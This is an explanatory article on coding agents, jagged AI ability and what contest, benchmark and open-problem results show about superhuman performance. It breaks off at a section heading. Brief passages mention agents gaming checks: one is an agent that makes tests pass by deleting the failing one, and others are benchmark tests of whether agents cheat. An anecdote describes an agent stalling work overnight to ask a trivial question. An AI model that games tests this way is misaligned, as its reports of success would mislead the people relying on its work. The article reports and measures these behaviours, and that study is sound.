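# Superhuman coding agents and uneven AI ability: what success on checkable tasks shows about general intelligence

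## What are coding agents, verifiable tasks and superhuman performance?

A coding agent is a system that writes and repairs software on request. It combines a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text piece by piece, with ordinary software that lets the model read files, run commands, see the results and try again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. As of late 2026, such agents beat skilled people at some tasks whose results a machine can check, but the same models fall short of professional standards on much of the work that people have to judge. Whether a system with such uneven abilities counts as generally intelligent or superhuman depends partly on the evidence and partly on how those terms are defined.

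### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a web shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but charges $4.99 for delivery when a customer spends exactly $50. Its programmers have a test suite, a program that runs the shop's code on known cases and checks the results against the right answers, and one of the tests fails. A programmer types "fix the failing tests" into a coding agent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the same request as its example and breaks the work into six steps: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

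Coding agents run on a fairly simple loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model builds a prompt, a long text containing the programmer's request, a list of tools the model may use and some facts about the computer. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. In this example, the model first requests a run of the test suite. The software runs the tests, adds the output (expected 0.00, got 4.99) to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Next the model requests a search for the word "delivery", then the contents of a file, which includes the line `if total > 50`. It requests an edit that changes `>` to `>=`, then another run of the tests.

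This time the delivery test passes but a different one fails. The code that prints invoices has its own copy of the rule, still with the old sign, so the checkout and the invoice now disagree. The error output includes the name of the invoice file. The model opens that file, makes the same change and runs the suite a third time, and no tests fail. It then tells the programmer in one sentence what it changed. That reply contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

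In Codex, only the prompt carries over from one model call to the next, and it grows with every command and its output. Each model has a context window, a limit on how much text one call can handle. Bolin points out that an agent could exhaust the context window by making hundreds of tool calls for a single request. Codex therefore replaces the prompt with a shorter one once it passes a set length. Claude Code does much the same, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can be lost this way.

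The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the tests pass. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges the task complete or needs more information. An agent can therefore stop while tests are still failing, or when every test passes only because it deleted the one that failed.

### The model and its harness

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The model can easily be replaced without changing the harness. A Claude Code user can switch models during a session, and the Codex harness works with any model service that follows the same interface.

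Lynch (2026), a software developer, compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, and thinks the harness is holding the model back. Lynch asked a harness called OpenCode to add passphrase protection to a file-sharing app. It split the job into ten subtasks and did them one at a time, though they could have run in parallel. Another agent, left with a long job overnight, stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch (a working copy of the code) and sat idle until morning. The harness may not be the only cause of that failure, since a model wrote the question. These are anecdotes rather than measurements, but the distinction between model and harness matters for interpreting any result. A programming score for "Claude" or "GPT" is a score for one model in one harness, and changing either can change the score. Lynch uses "agent" for the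 harness alone, while Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses it for the whole loop of model, tools, memory and feedback, which is more useful for discussing what the system can do.

### From Claude Code to Fable 5.2

Anthropic introduced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, alongside the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. Willison (2026), a programmer, writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that for most of 2025 Claude Code needed correcting too often to save much time. That changed with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, the first model whose default results Willison found generally right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, had a similar effect on Codex. Willison also quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, as saying that coding agents "basically didn’t work before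 December and basically work since".

Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026. The US government placed it under export controls after three days, and users regained access on 1 July. Willison now uses "Fable class" for models that will keep working until they reach a solution if someone defines the goal and supplies the tools. Willison includes Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the later Fable models, up to Fable 5.2, and thinks Google's Gemini 4 Neon may belong too.

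One episode in this account suggests caution about drawing fixed boundaries around what AI can do. In August, Fable 5 built Willison a game that looked right but played badly, and in a September talk Willison reassured people that designing something fun was still a human job. Within weeks, Willison told Opus 5.5 to make a dull strategy game a lot more fun. The model spent twelve hours playtesting and rebalancing it, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. This is one enthusiast's experience with their own games.

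### Which tasks can a machine check?

A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check cheaply and reliably, usually with a program. Checking is often much easier than doing. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to confirm, an example from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check in the way that matters for AI:

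- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the outcome of the check tracks real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Few tasks have all five in full, so it helps to think of a scale.

Sorting a list is one of the easier tasks to check. Given n numbers, an output b is correct when b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ and b contains exactly the numbers that went in. A few lines of code can test both conditions without an answer key. But a program that sorts a thousand test lists correctly may still fail on the next one, and only a proof can rule that out.

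Checking that a new program matches the output of an existing one is a little harder. The old program's output is treated as correct, so one can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. But the comparison covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

When a coding agent's task is to speed up a routine, its attempts can be scored by running time. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, running time can rank any two attempts. But timings vary between runs and depend on the machine and the data. The faster routine also has to give the right answers, so scoring requires a correctness test too.

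Automatic checks can only partly test whether an interface is usable. A program can confirm that every button does something. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, which seems right if "works" means that its features function. But finding out whether newcomers can find a button, or give up and leave, requires testing the site with newcomers and debating which newcomers should count.

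Choosing a research question is among the hardest tasks to check. It may take years to see evidence of whether the choice was good, and by then the results also depend on how well the researchers did the work and how lucky they were. Nobody sees what the rejected question would have led to. Wei's example of slow checking is a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but testing it on a population would take years.

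A task's place on this scale can change. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest, say, or a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. The delivery bug was verifiable because somebody had already written the test. So when an agent succeeds at a "verifiable task", whoever built the check may deserve part of the credit. The value of the success also depends on what the check covers.

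In *Verifiability*, Karpathy treats a task as verifiable if an AI can practise it in training. This requires an environment in which the AI can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. Karpathy expects AI to improve fastest at these tasks, possibly surpassing top experts.

### Superhuman compared with whom?

"Superhuman" is best kept for performance above that of the best human experts on a stated task, with stated limits on time, tools and cost. Unless all of these are specified, the word can mean almost anything. In the invented contest below, contestants try to speed up a routine that takes 100 seconds to run. Each entry is the running time a contestant achieves, so lower is better.

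| Time allowed | Agent | Median professional | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 s | 90 s | 70 s |
| 40 hours | 35 s | 50 s | 20 s |

Whether the agent is superhuman depends on the time limit, so someone could truthfully publish either result. It is superhuman when the limit is one hour. Over a working week, it still beats the median professional but clearly loses to the best expert, who has had time to understand the problem and redesign the routine, while the agent has mostly stopped making progress.

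Comparing the agent and the expert on equal budgets can put the agent back ahead. If the expert charges $150 an hour, forty hours cost $6,000. If one long run of the agent costs $200, the same money buys thirty runs. A clock and a test suite can pick out the fastest correct version, so nobody has to read the other twenty-nine. If one run in thirty reaches 18 seconds, the agent wins. This approach depends on the results being easy to check. Thirty agent-written proposals for a research project are worth little more than one unless somebody can tell which is best.

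The human baseline needs to be defined with the same care. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two main baselines: a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Its own method compares a model without tools to people without tools, which the paper calls a simplification because in practice both will have tools such as calculators and search engines. The simplification is large for programming, where an expert working alone, an expert using a coding agent and a team of experts are all different baselines. An agent might outperform an expert working alone but add nothing when the two work together, or perform worse than the expert but still make their joint work much faster.

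### The uneven profile

An uneven profile, also called spiky or jagged, is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent and seems hard only because humans are bad at it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at picking out the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s.

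Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the claim. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers leave these out because they find them dull or hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the ones that are hard for people are bound to be easy for machines. This seems a good argument against using the paradox to forecast which skill AI will acquire next, but it doesn't refute Erdil's milder version, that difficulty for humans is at best a weak guide to difficulty for AI. Narayanan also suggests that machine reasoning is limited by a lack of verifiers. A chess program gets instant, accurate feedback on millions of games, and nothing comparable exists for legal arguments. On that view, how easily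 a task can be checked predicts AI performance better than how easy the task is for humans.

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through an experiment on 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a journal article they first posted as a paper in September 2023. Each consultant did a first task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some training in how to use it.

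About half of the consultants (385) developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Human graders rated their answers 30% higher in quality than the control group's, or 34% higher with the training. The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which brand to invest in, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training, an average drop of 19 percentage points. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

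GPT-4 as it stood in spring 2023 is far behind current models, and these results don't indicate which tasks a 2026 system would fail. The experiment shows that AI can handle one task and struggle with another that seems about as difficult, and that highly selected professionals can miss the difference. It can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would struggle and tested it beforehand to make sure. The experiment also measured people using AI, whereas "jagged" has since come to describe the AI itself.

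Karpathy gave that second sense its usual name, "jagged intelligence". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the term to a post of 25 July 2024, in which Karpathy remarked that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems and still get wrong which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, one of the consultant study's researchers, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that the phrase might have come from there. Press accounts such as The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) credit Karpathy with coining it. By April 2025 Mollick was describing the leading models as a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), claiming that they had a kind of artificial general intelligence even though their skills were uneven.

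People are also better at some tasks than others, so Morris and colleagues use groups of people as the baseline and count a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. A model that was worse than people by the same margin at every task would not be jagged by this definition, and neither would one that was better by the same margin at every task.

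## Which tasks have coding agents done better than the best humans?

Programming contests are the clearest cases of AI beating the best humans, because people and machines get the same problems and the same deadline. In 2026 AI systems outscored every human contestant at two leading contests. The evidence is weaker for optimisation work, such as making a program run faster, because few experts have tried the same tasks under the same conditions. AI systems have also solved problems in mathematics and cryptography that nobody had solved before. These results can surpass years of human effort, but they don't show how often similar attempts fail.

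### The 2025 contests

In a typical programming contest, the organisers write the problems and a program runs each submitted solution on test inputs that the contestants never see. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Each team had three students and one computer, and a solution earned credit only if it passed every test.

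OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Eleven problems took one submission each and the hardest took nine, for a total of 20. The St Petersburg team made 21 submissions for its 11 problems, according to the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's system therefore didn't win by submitting more guesses, though it may have written and discarded many solutions before submitting any. It could run its own code but had no internet access. Its submissions went to an official ICPC judge alongside the human entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

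Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, fast enough for second place. No human team solved one of the ten, Problem C. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts, each of which could be open, closed or partly open. The number of possible settings is infinite, so a program can't try them all. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini instead gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the best duct settings. Gemini then used a result from game theory, the minimax theorem, to turn the problem into a search for the priorities that constrain the flow most. Those priorities are at the bottom of a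 bowl-shaped curve, so a program can find them by repeatedly narrowing the range.

Gemini found this solution within half an hour but failed on two problems that human teams solved. ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

ICPC contestants are outstanding students, but not necessarily the best programmers in the world. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school pupils. OpenAI's system came sixth there in 2025 against 330 human contestants. A year earlier, an OpenAI system placed only in the 49th percentile.

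The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo have a stronger field, with a dozen of the world's top competitive programmers in each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants look for exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. In the heuristic division, they work on an open-ended problem, such as a scheduling puzzle, and are ranked by how good their solutions are. In 2025 an OpenAI model entered the heuristic division, ran for ten hours without human help and led for most of that time. Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, then overtook it and finished with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a lead of roughly 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Dębiak had previously worked for OpenAI, heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported.

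### The 2026 contests

OpenAI won both AtCoder divisions in 2026. The heuristic contest had one problem and lasted two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and AtCoder determined the final ranking by running each contestant's last submission on new inputs. A program tuned too closely to the earlier inputs would therefore drop in the ranking.

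Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to help the humans, but the AI still won. Psyho said that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors" and guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed how uncertain this was. This expert's rough guess suggests that the AI's lead depended on the time limit and that the humans might have caught up eventually.

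The algorithm contest followed the next day and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five problems for the maximum 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or problem E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system made several failed attempts at problems D and E in the first two hours. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Psyho took this as a sign that AI can now work its way to a solution it doesn't find quickly. Failed attempts mattered little in this contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) sets a penalty of five minutes for each wrong submission, and penalties only break ties on points.

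Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 in a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest, without internet access. He also said that OpenAI's models could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder set the problems and judged the answers. The Decoder's account doesn't include how much computing power the system used, so it doesn't show whether the system would also have won on an equal budget. These are probably the strongest superhuman results that any coding system has achieved against opponents of this calibre under the same time limit.

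An NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems from the August 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where the top human scored 498.27. The contest had 375 contestants from 92 countries and territories, according to Zhong (2026), in *IOI 2026*. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) write in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they know of no earlier AI that outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. Their system worked on the problems during the contest, before the organisers made them public, under the same time limits, submission limits and internet ban as the human contestants. Some caution is reasonable because the system was not an official entrant, nobody from the IOI supervised it, and a team that does badly in an unofficial run can choose not to report it.

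The IOI divides each problem into subtasks, and contestants earn points for every subtask they solve. They may submit up to 50 programs per problem. NVIDIA's system used that allowance in five rounds:

1. The model wrote up to 200 programs for each problem, and the system removed any that were invalid.
2. The system grouped similar programs together and submitted ten that differed from one another.
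3. The judge returned a score for each subtask.
4. The system put those scores and three of the earlier programs into the next prompt, and the model wrote a new batch.
5. In the last round the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. It also wrote code to generate test inputs and a script to rank the programs, and the system submitted the top ten.

That is up to 1,800 programs per problem. Writing many programs and learning from the judge's scores raised the model's scores substantially. On the previous year's problems, an earlier version averaged 304 points when it could submit only one program per problem. With all five rounds it averaged 502, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

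The live run used up to 760 GPUs, the processors on which AI models run, whereas each human worked alone with a computer. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources were unequal. After the contest, they ran a simpler version of the procedure five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The live result was therefore not a fluke, but the lowest-scoring of these runs would have narrowly lost to the top human. That human also competed only once, and might have scored higher or lower on another day.

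There is no 2026 ICPC result to compare with OpenAI's perfect score. The organisers had scheduled the finals in Dubai for 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

### Making programs faster

Anthropic has used an optimisation task to hire performance engineers, who make software run faster. Candidates get a program for a simulated chip and try to make it run in fewer clock cycles, which the simulator counts exactly.

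When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model had beaten every human candidate within the test's two-hour limit. The model made many attempts in parallel, and Anthropic's software selected among them. According to Anthropic's notes published with the test, the best human result in two hours is about 1,790 cycles. Opus 4.5 reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 after eleven and a half. However, the best human solution without a time limit was substantially better than any of the model's. Anthropic did not reveal that number. Tristan Hume, the engineer who designed the test, wrote in January 2026 that people with unlimited time could still outperform the models.

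The people in this comparison were job applicants. Some were doubtless excellent, but they were not selected as the world's best performance engineers. They could also use AI tools on the test, so their scores don't measure unaided human skill. The original result supports a claim only about two hours of work, but several newer models have followed Opus 4.5, and they may have overtaken the best human solution too.

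The evidence on GPU kernels has a different weakness. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and a faster kernel makes an AI model cheaper to train or use. Clark reported in *Import AI 464* in mid-2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable had topped a benchmark called KernelBench-Mega, with code that ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised baseline written in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI software.

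| Model | Speed relative to the PyTorch baseline |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 18.71× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4× |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.14× |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.34× |

Fable's solution combined all the work into one large kernel, which the benchmark's maintainer called the first genuine "megakernel" submitted. The other high-scoring entries started 4 to 14 separate kernels for each token, or piece of text, that a language model produced, and starting a kernel takes time.

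This is impressive engineering, but all four entries came from AI models and the baseline is software. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports no score from an expert GPU programmer on the same problem. Without one, the benchmark can show that Fable writes kernels better than earlier models, but not that it is superhuman.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem sets a demanding human baseline, the best result anyone has achieved since it was posed, so an AI's success can't be attributed to a human opponent having a bad day. But the AI and the humans don't work under the same time limit. People may have spent decades on the problem or hardly looked at it, and an AI company can choose which problems to try.

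HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each lost bit roughly halves the work an attacker must do, so losing half of them weakens the scheme severely.

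The model took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 to run and worked with one researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. That is strong evidence that the attack works, since the designers had every reason to look for a mistake in it. The comparison with human experts is less exact, because reviewers had other candidates to study and nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK. The result also belongs jointly to the model and the researcher, and the time and cost figures don't show which of them suggested the decisive idea.

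In October 2026 an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to work out the origin of the "seed" numbers used in a US cryptography standard adopted in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the numbers without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less likely.

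Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Regenerating the exact numbers is strong proof of where they came from, so this was an almost ideal verifiable task. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so their failure may reflect a false lead more than a lack of skill. The model's success in half an hour was useful, but it is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than the attack on HAWK.

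In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can trust a long proof without asking experts to read it all. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smoothly moving fluid could "blow up", meaning that the equations of fluid flow give infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

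About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century, of work. People dispute how much the agents relied on human ideas, and the proof checker can't resolve this because it only confirms that the theorem is true. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, as *Live Science* reported in September. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy help from AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

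Willison links OpenAI's mathematical results from August to an idea from Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. In June, Tao described a future of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split up a problem, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. The Navier–Stokes dispute is partly about whether people and AI still divide the work this way.

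In announcing its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports smaller results that can be compared with a precise human record. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but some, such as 11 and 13, are still close together. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that number to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186, though "helped" could mean anything from checking a calculation to finding the whole argument. The model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs with verification materials and a shortened version of the model's reasoning.

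### Finding flaws in software

Attacks on software are also easy to check, since an attack either works on its target or doesn't. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require turning known software flaws into working attacks, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. A model might do well on known flaws partly because it saw descriptions of them in training, so OpenAI built a newer set from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on those and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

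During that evaluation, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate assessments led by human experts, a version without its usual safeguards used previously unknown flaws to break into hardened web browsers. Only rare specialists can do this, but OpenAI reports no scores for them on the same tasks. The results show that the model has an expert skill and has improved at it very quickly. The attack on HAWK is stronger evidence that AI can find weaknesses the best humans have missed, because people had deliberately searched for them.

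### How often do the agents fail?

Companies announce their successes, and a list of successes can make a system look far more reliable than it is. If a company's agents attempt 500 open problems and solve five, the company can truthfully announce five breakthroughs even though the agents failed 99% of the time. The five solutions are still correct, so this selection has little bearing on whether an agent has ever beaten the best humans at something. However, it makes the announced successes a poor guide to how an agent will do on the next problem.

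In December 2025 an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder optimisation contest against 804 humans. Contestants had to decide in what order to upgrade machines that made apples, machines that built those machines, and so on. The problem's author had expected language models to struggle, because a high score seemed to require the kind of insight that people get from experimenting. The agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, costing about $1,300 in total. It found a method the author had not anticipated, which could reorganise large parts of the plan at once instead of making only small changes. After reading its logs, the author thought that people still reasoned more accurately about part of the problem but could not match the number of things the agent had tried.

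The December win was the agent's first after many contests. Its rating, which takes its other results into account, was equivalent to 66th place among active human contestants, so judging it by that win alone would greatly overestimate its ability. OpenAI's two victories at the 2026 World Tour Finals show that the best systems have since moved well past that level, but two contests are also a small sample.

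AI success was similarly uneven at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. An NVIDIA system entered officially and won a gold medal with 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system got full marks on four of the six problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. It found the six proofs it submitted within 1,464 GPU-hours, and the whole run used about 4,800. With more computing after the deadline, the system produced a better but still incomplete proof for Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

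Comparable records for open problems are scarce. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with known answers, but that doesn't mean it has a 97.6% chance of solving a problem that nobody has solved. To estimate that chance, someone would have to publish a list of open problems in advance and record every attempt, including failures. Human success rates would be just as hard to establish, since mathematicians seldom publish lists of the problems they gave up on.

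## How large a software project can an agent finish alone?

Software projects can take months, compared with hours for contest problems, and a mistake in the first week may cause no trouble until the tenth. By mid-2026 a coding agent could rebuild an existing program of about 16,000 lines in less than a day, work that would probably take a programmer weeks. Agents still failed on the largest programs researchers gave them. The size of the project an agent can finish depends a great deal on how easily it can check its own progress. It also depends on how often the agent has to succeed, because the projects it finishes half the time are far longer than the ones it finishes reliably.

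### Rebuilding a program without its source code

MirrorCode is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents and funded the project. The agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and some example tests. Without internet access, it must write a new program that behaves exactly like the original. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, bioinformatics software and compression tools. Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in April.

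The agent can settle most questions about what the new program should do by running the original. If a command is documented only as sorting a list, the agent can run it on a list with ties and blank lines, then write code that produces the same output. It still has to decide how to organise the new program, since it has no original code to translate.

Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. The new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, so one stray space fails a test. The agent can run some of the tests any number of times, but on average 34% stay hidden. Without hidden tests, an agent could store the right output for every test in a table and look it up. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if it passes every test. It scores the program on a separate system that has no copy of the original, so the new program can't call the old one.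 Epoch also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many programming benchmarks spend $1 to $10 on a task that would take a person weeks.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* covers the first full results, in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Every model could rebuild small programs, such as an identification-code generator, but none solved any task in the group of largest programs. The 19-day run was on one of the largest tasks, so it presumably failed too. Unsuccessful attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. The targets include pkl, a configuration language from Apple with about 61,000 lines of code, according to Import AI (2026). Leading models from a year earlier would have scored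 about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

Epoch's public leaderboard is harder. It uses only the 15 medium and large programs, and the agent must write each one in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. The agent gets three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Epoch says the benchmark is not fully solved. Leaderboard scores aren't comparable with the 56%, because that figure included the easy programs and a seven-day limit would have cut off the 19-day run. Opus 4.7 also has stronger successors, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the 56% is best read as a record of what agents could do in mid-2026.

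### The gotree case

In the best-known MirrorCode result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with diagrams of how species are related, in 14 hours for $251. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands.

The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for editing dates. The task therefore counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, but Epoch reasonably calls the result near-perfect, since most biologists would never notice the difference.

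Epoch and METR estimate that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job, which is a very wide range. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent between 6 and 49 times as fast as the engineer. The estimate is also only for copying gotree, whose behaviour was already settled. Its original developers would have had to find out which commands biologists needed.

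The models may also have memorised some of the code they were asked to rebuild, since the target programs are open source and were probably in their training data. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it, while failing on others that did. Memorisation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but Epoch says it can't rule out that it helped somewhat.

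### Why ProgramBench scores are so much lower

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., May 2026) gave agents almost the same problem and got a very different result. It tested nine models on 200 programs, and no model fully rebuilt any of them. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on just 3% of the programs.

| | MirrorCode, first full results | ProgramBench, first results |
|---|---|---|
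| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | About two-thirds, on average | None |
| Limits per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Fully solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Size doesn't explain the gap. ProgramBench includes some very large programs, such as the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, but half of its programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, making them much smaller than gotree.

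Feedback probably explains more of it. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests and see what it still has wrong. A ProgramBench agent never sees the tests, so it has to devise its own comparisons with the original and decide when it has made enough. Opus 4.7 stopped rather early, after an average of 93 calls per program, far below the limit of 1,000 steps. It spent an average of $3.81 per program, about a sixty-sixth of the cost of the gotree run. GPT 5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls. But persistence alone didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 475 calls per program at a cost of $27.09 and still did slightly worse than Opus 4.7.

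Both benchmarks require a perfect score, which is especially hard to get on programs with many tests. The median ProgramBench program has 770 tests. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all 770 would be 0.999⁷⁷⁰, or about 46%. For the program with 14,645 tests, the chance would be less than one in a million. Real tests aren't independent, since one bug can cause fifty failures at once, but the calculation shows how a nearly working program can count as a failure.

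Some ProgramBench tests may also be unfair, because an AI agent wrote them with access to the original source code and could have tested behaviour that nobody would discover without it. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented command or option. The audit doesn't show how likely an agent is to find every odd case within a documented command. The company Vetto has since released *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks with extra checks for fairness, duplicate tests and opportunities to cheat.

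The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each difference matters. But the ProgramBench result shows that a model that can rebuild a 16,000-line program under good conditions may do badly at smaller ones when it has to organise its own testing.

### Two very large projects and a compiler

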